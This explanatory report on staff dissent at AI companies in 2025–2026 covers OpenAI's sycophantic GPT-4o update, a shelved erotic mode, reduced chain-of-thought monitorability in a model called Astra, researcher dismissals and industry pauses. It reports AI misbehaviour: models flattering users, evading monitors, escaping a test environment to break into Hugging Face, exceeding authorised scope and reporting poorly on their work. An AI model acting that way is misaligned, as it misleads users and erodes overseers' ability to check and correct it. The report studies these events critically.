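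The 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. That is little more than 1 per cent of even Google's smaller 2018 workforce. Fear probably explains some of the difference, but some employees had not heard of the letter, and others may have come to support military work. The number of signatures cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

According to HR NEWS' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. She and some of her colleagues had been organising a union at DeepMind for about a year before she left, and in May 2026 employees formally asked Google to recognise one. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* lists their demands, which include restoring the 2018 pledge, creating an independent ethics body and letting employees opt out of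 projects on moral grounds.

On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said that it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to decide. If the unions win, British law will require the company to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not to give staff a say in which military contracts it signs.

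## Two decisions about ChatGPT: the April 2025 update and the erotic mode

In 2025 and 2026, people inside OpenAI or advising it objected to two changes to ChatGPT. The first was an update that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI released it despite its own testers' doubts and withdrew it within days. The second was a mode for erotic conversations with adults, which OpenAI announced, delayed several times and shelved before release. None of the objectors could veto either change.

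### How flattery entered the training

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes answers to a prompt.
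2. Several reward signals score each answer, for example for correctness, helpfulness and safety.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people often rate an answer before they can tell whether it was any good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up before finding out whether the plan works. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models that predict people's preferences often scored a well-written answer confirming a common misconception above a more accurate one.

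The effect depends on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose there are only two signals, one for quality and one for user ratings, and w is the weight of the ratings:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × rating

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9 (invented numbers). If user ratings have a weight w of 0.2 and quality has the remaining 0.8, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Once w passes 0.375, training makes flattery more likely, although nobody asked for it and the frank answer still scores higher on quality.

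OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its explanation is similar. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Programming language designers have the same problem when they review features one at a time.

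### What the testers noticed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account. The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and others the old one. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it daily. HH also generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without live users.

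Before a launch, OpenAI's specialists also talk to the model at length to see how it behaves, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the channel existed before the launch, as the order of their story suggests, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account implies. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves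 but made only a vague remark in their formal feedback.

OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April, and Sam Altman announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In one of the more worrying cases, described by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them.

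By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Going back to the earlier version, called GG, solved only part of the problem. GG dated from late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It had no quick way to remove GG's flattery and keep the better mathematics, because both were part of the same trained model, whereas a programmer can often remove one function from ordinary software and keep the rest.

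The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Few of the cases can be due to HH, which was available for only a few days, and a list of cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Still, the cases show that excessive agreement could harm users.

### Why the number won

OpenAI describes its choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That description makes the launch easy to defend, because a manager could not tell from "slightly off" how serious the fault was or how to fix it. The testers were also a small group of specialists, while the A/B tests recorded the reactions of actual users. It would have been reasonable to discount the testers' misgivings if they had often had similar ones about updates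 that turned out well, but OpenAI has not published how often that happened.

But the A/B tests were poor evidence about the testers' concern. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the measures in the tests, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well because it flattered them.

A higher daily return rate was not clear evidence of a better product either. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more.

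The testers needed a test for flattery. In a simple version, they could give the model the same weak business plan many times, presenting it as the user's own in half the trials and as a stranger's in the other half. If the model gave the plan an average of 8 out of 10 when it was presented as the user's and 5 when it was presented as a stranger's, the 3-point gap would measure flattery. Managers could then set a limit and refuse to release a model that exceeded it.

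OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on one and had not made it part of the launch process. OpenAI's test results therefore measured HH's benefits but not its main fault, sycophancy. The people who decide which tests to build can settle much of a later dispute in advance.

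### New launch rules and a later update

OpenAI admitted that the launch was "the wrong call" and announced several changes:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (invented facts) could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
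- OpenAI would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change mattered most for the testers. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Under the new rule, a tester's unease could be enough to block one, though managers would still decide whether to act on it. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the company's fixes, and that it was still unclear who had approved the April launch.

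The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

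A year later, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental health test.

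OpenAI published these losses, as it had promised in 2025, but its release note included no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. The update suggests that OpenAI will now accept worse scores in exchange for a better tone, though outsiders cannot judge whether the improvement was worth the extra errors.

### The case for an erotic mode

OpenAI employees had argued about sexual chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

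In October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax this restriction and, from December, let age-verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says he gave employees no warning. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside wellbeing experts hours before the announcement.

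Altman mainly argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He wrote that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world", and he later presented erotica as just one example of giving adults more freedom. He also argued that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for people's mental health and could now safely relax most of those restrictions because it had mitigated the serious problems. The mode would produce only text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026).

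The argument from freedom is serious, because adults may read and write erotic fiction, and a ban on it in ChatGPT affects novelists as well as people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot. The claim about mental health was weaker, because although GPT-5 handled conversations on that subject better than GPT-4o, this did not show that erotic conversations would be safe for people already attached to a chatbot. Altman also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be optimistic about the risks.

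### What advisers, staff and investors said

The eight members of the wellbeing council unanimously opposed the mode when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member referred to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, and OpenAI's announcement of the group, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), stated that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

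Some employees shared the council's worry about attachment and also thought that people might use the mode compulsively, ask for increasingly extreme content and neglect their real relationships. Others asked whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that one senior employee left partly because of the plan and later said that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

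Investors were more concerned about OpenAI's reputation. Some asked why it would take the risk for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes their concern partly to Grok, a chatbot from the rival company xAI, which had recently generated fake nude images of real people, including children.

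Meanwhile, OpenAI had to train its models to produce some sexual content after previously training them to avoid it. When engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The company also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent.

### The age check

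OpenAI planned to keep minors out partly with software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, this software at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

About 12 million minors a week could therefore have passed the check. Fewer would probably have used the mode, since many would not have looked for it and OpenAI might have added other checks. The error rate may also have fallen later.

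According to The Next Web, the software might misclassify about 10 per cent of all users. That would include adults it took for minors, so the number of minors who would have got through can't be calculated from this figure. If the figure, too, is the share of minors whom the software took for adults, 10 million would have got through.

OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but with so many young users, even a very good system would let many through. To keep the number below 100,000 a week, OpenAI would have needed an error rate no higher than 0.1 per cent.

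OpenAI could have made the age check stricter, but the software would then have mistaken more adults for minors. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, of whom roughly 700 million would have been adults, so wrongly excluding 5 per cent of adults would have affected 35 million people. Checking identity documents would be more reliable, but people would have to give OpenAI more personal information.

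### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, one of the erotic mode's critics, lost her job before OpenAI shelved the mode. She led the product policy team, which wrote the rules for how people could use OpenAI's products. According to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, she had told colleagues that the mode could harm users. She also believed that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation content were not effective enough and that the company could not keep adult material away from teenagers.

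OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

The public evidence does not settle whose account is right. She objected before she was dismissed, but that does not show that her objections were the reason. Several other employees also had concerns about the mode, and there are no reports that OpenAI dismissed any of them over it. The allegation against her has no bearing on whether her warnings about the mode were sound.

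### Why OpenAI shelved the mode

OpenAI first moved the launch of the erotic mode from December to early 2026. At the start of March it postponed the mode again to work on things that mattered to more users, but said it was still coming. It also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. Later that month it put the mode on hold indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, and that it wanted to do long-term research first.

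OpenAI's change of strategy best explains the timing. In the same week, the company announced it would close Sora, its video-generation app. Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes both decisions as part of a move towards products for businesses and away from what OpenAI called "side quests". Sriram, reporting for Reuters, likewise gives the focus on core products as the reason for shelving the mode. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible initial public offering, which gave it more reason to listen to investors. The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive.

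The advisers seem to have had less direct influence, because OpenAI continued with the project for about two months after they unanimously opposed it. But investors feared for OpenAI's reputation largely because the mode might harm people in the ways that advisers and staff had described. At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The technical problems also mattered, because OpenAI might have launched the mode before its strategy changed if engineers had solved them by December.

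These explanations come mostly from anonymous sources who spoke to two newspapers. OpenAI has not published any record of the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether objections from investors alone, or from staff alone, would have led it to shelve the mode. The testers who doubted HH learned within two days whether they were right, but the critics' predictions about the erotic mode can't be checked because it never reached the public.

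The critics of the erotic mode had two advantages over those testers. They could cite the error rate of the age check, while supporters had no A/B test to show that users liked the mode. They also had more time. OpenAI had finished HH and could reverse it in about a day, so launching it seemed low-risk. The erotic mode was unfinished for months after Altman had announced it, so its critics could keep arguing while engineers worked on it.

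### Since March 2026

OpenAI has not formally abandoned the erotic mode. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content.

OpenAI has meanwhile relied more heavily on estimating users' ages. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI automatically enrols every user it can identify as under 18. A teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult gets the ordinary version. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teen version and judged it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

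In October the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that this reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. OpenAI describes the flattery in the April 2025 update as an unintended result of training, so the states may have difficulty proving from that episode alone that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter. But OpenAI has also acknowledged that it launched the update after some of its testers had raised doubts.

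## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: less readable models and the pace of progress

In 2026 some of OpenAI's safety researchers objected to a change in the design of the company's models that seemed to make them more capable, but perhaps also harder to supervise. Users could hardly see this change, whereas they had noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days and would have noticed an erotic mode. OpenAI dismissed three of these researchers in October. By then, employees of several AI companies were questioning capability growth as a whole, and OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had slowed some of their work.

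### How a model can reason without writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which does calculations on the results of the one before. It then starts again at the first layer for the next token. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do one after another before it has to write the next token.

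For a longer calculation, the model can write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. This text is called its chain of thought. OpenAI introduced models that work this way in 2024, and they could solve problems that earlier models could not. Researchers could also supervise them by reading the chain of thought. Monitorability is the extent to which people, or other programs, can tell from a model's chain of thought what it is doing and why.

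According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers at least twice before it writes a token. A model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200. It does about as much calculation as the larger model but stores only 100 layers, so it needs less memory and costs less to run.

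The drawback is that such a model may need fewer notes. Suppose a problem takes S calculations in sequence, and a model has L layers and uses them r times for each token. In the simplest case:

minimum number of tokens = S / (L × r)

If S is 1,000 and L is 100, an ordinary model has to write at least 10 tokens. A model that uses its layers twice needs 5, and one that uses them ten times could write the answer immediately. Real models are much messier and usually write far more than the minimum, but the formula shows why extra depth can replace written reasoning. Engineers could get the same effect by adding ordinary layers, but that would take extra memory, much of which recurrent depth avoids.

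### What the tests found

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card that reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

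OpenAI also gave reasons for less concern. The most worrying results came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning it kept more reliably to its developers' aims and limits.

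These results are difficult to combine. A monitor that relies partly on what a model writes may raise fewer flags when the model writes less, even if the model behaves no better, though its actions remain visible. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 20 per cent of such tasks (an invented figure), its odds would have been 0.25 and Astra's 2.15, a success rate of about 68 per cent. The test shows that Astra needs to write out less of its reasoning, but not that it conceals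 anything.

The design leaked on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and said the "depth of the computation graph" in the company's most capable current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, its 2023 model. This depth is the number of calculations done in sequence before the model produces a token, which is L × r in the formula above.

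By that formula, doubling the depth would at most halve the minimum amount of writing. Pachocki's reply is a good answer to anyone who thought Astra could already do most of its reasoning unseen. It is a weaker answer to the system card, because OpenAI had measured a substantial decrease in monitorability, whatever the cause. Some of the decrease may have been unrelated to recurrent depth, since more capable models may need fewer notes. OpenAI told Axios that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*).

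The critics were mostly worried about later models, because if using layers twice makes a model better and cheaper, a competitor has a reason to use them four times. Pachocki partly agreed, saying he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi found this alarming. The result fits the critics' prediction about monitorability, but it does not show that OpenAI had used more recurrent depth.

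### What the three researchers wanted

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on this problem before joining OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought as a way to supervise models. Wang and leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, in which companies would agree not to pursue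 designs that stopped people from seeing a model's notes. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

They wanted an agreement between companies because a company that gave up such a design alone might fall behind. But negotiating an agreement requires talking to people outside the company, and OpenAI regarded the design of its models as one of its most valuable secrets.

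Korbak's work raised the same difficulty. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and made Korbak the main technical contact for the investigation. He argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed METR a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs.

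Wang led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the researchers, she also coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development.

### The dismissals

After The Information's article, OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

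Each described a different reason:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the cause was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". He said he received no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Wang wrote that the only reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

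On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking the story to The Information and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from it.
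2. It should preserve the monitorability of its frontier models. While AI companies rely on monitoring for safety, none of them should adopt designs that weaken it further.
3. It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and should state clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in the letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader had already strongly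 agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### What nobody has proved

No public evidence identifies the person who gave The Information its story. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny it. OpenAI has not published its evidence that the researchers mishandled sensitive information or explained what the further breach of trust was. The researchers have not shown that their advocacy led to their dismissal, although Korbak and Balesni say they believe it did.

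OpenAI's earlier conduct partly supports its denial. It had given Korbak a central part in a sensitive investigation and tolerated public criticism from him. The blog thezvi quotes an earlier post in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Companies can also have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private.

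The researchers' suspicion is reasonable too. A company that had retaliated against its critics would be unlikely to admit it, and OpenAI told the three researchers different things. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, and that Signal, though not an approved way to communicate, was not the only reason for the dismissals. These statements leave it unclear what each researcher did wrong. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

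Balesni seemed unsure. He later wrote that part of him wished it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other objectors. The researchers' safety work included talking to outsiders, so punishing them only for how they did it could still make their colleagues afraid to do the same work. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak to outside organisations or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from somebody with a grievance, but people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly. Whoever is right, clearer rules would help employees know which conversations could get them dismissed.

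### The letter about the pace of development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for regulating the pace of AI development. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at those companies. The three dismissed researchers say that 394 signatories worked at OpenAI.

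That is a larger share than the roughly 5 per cent of Google's staff who signed the letter against Project Maven, but Wang's figure is an estimate, and the risks of signing were different. The Maven letter challenged a contract that Google's management had chosen, while "Pacing the Frontier" had the support of some company leaders, including Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It asked the government to act, so managers could sign it without promising to change anything at their own companies.

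In The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, AFP called the letter a petition for an industry-wide slowdown. But Infobae says the letter does not ask companies to slow down now, and cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the signatories wanted to be able to pause if they ever needed to. The 1,386 signatories should therefore not all be counted as opponents of training larger models.

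### Resignations

Other employees left, including at least four prominent people who departed from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied, so these departures are not clear evidence of a common objection.

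Jacob Coxon was more pointed when he resigned from Anthropic in September. After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were trying to build very powerful AI first because they expected every rival to be less careful. He later told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, published days before he left, had shocked him.

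Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

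Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that no experiment could confirm, but similar estimates existed before these models. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey set no ten-year limit, however, and Hubinger and the respondents could be making the same mistake.

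Critics were more cynical, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerated the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Both companies were preparing to go public, so the suspicion was fair. But it doesn't explain Coxon very well, since he accused his own employer of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to demand different conditions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes the fear as genuine, based on months of conversations with staff, but admits that outsiders could not check such vague warnings.

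Coxon's resignation combined what Hirschman called exit and voice. He could no longer argue inside Anthropic, but resigning drew far more attention than an internal memo would have.

### Amodei's essay and the case against slowing down

On 12 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile article, quotes his main claim, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Hubinger endorsed the essay the same day and said the pace was becoming too fast for researchers to keep AI safe.

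Given the timing, Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published. It can't have persuaded him of the general idea, because Amodei had already signed the letter in July.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown that month. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI's greater investment in safety would "allow us to continue to progress model capability a lot". He and Amodei both wanted to keep improving the models, while some employees wanted to stop.

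Executives at both companies also argued that capability and safety largely go together, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better and might help researchers make later models safe. Astra's lower number of flags is some evidence for the first claim, subject to the doubts about monitoring. The second is a hope about future models, which Pachocki shared while warning that a race to build self-improving AI would be dangerous.

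Neither Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nor Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wanted to slow down, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*. But some of Meta's senior researchers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the company had reported behaviour in its models similar to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The White House opposed a pause mainly because of China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Donald Trump instead hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

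Bessent's argument is strong against a pause by American companies alone, because China could catch up while they waited. It is weaker against "Pacing the Frontier", which sought an international effort for this reason. But that plan would require a country to check whether its rival had slowed down. Bessent's reasoning resembles the reasoning Coxon attributed to Anthropic, with China in place of other companies. In both cases, each competitor can think it is acting sensibly while all of them move faster than they would like. A country that gets ahead with a model it cannot control may not gain much from its lead.

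### Pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI held back in several ways between August and October, and each time it could cite something its models had done or might be able to do:

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal system had used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
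| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authorised scope, or report on its work, as well as OpenAI wanted |

"Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling risky capabilities. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid internal progress had made its safeguards more urgent.

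Beatrice Nolan gives the dissenters more credit, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the July letter. She may be right, since many of the decision-makers had signed it. But a source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started the broader change in thinking at AI companies (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The article also lists other incidents, including 19 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded during hacking tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

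The incidents are enough to explain all three of OpenAI's decisions. The September pause followed a specific security failure, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. No similar evidence shows that a letter or a resignation stopped a particular training run.

Dissenters probably influenced how people interpreted the incidents. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation of the break-in, and Korbak helped METR conduct one. Without METR's report, outsiders would have known less about what the agents did, and Coxon might not have resigned when he did. Wang's word "pacing" also let executives support slower progress without calling for a halt.

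Anthropic was at first less willing than OpenAI to pause. In August, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described this as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company. Anthropic later delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first stage of training, to strengthen security. It also suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

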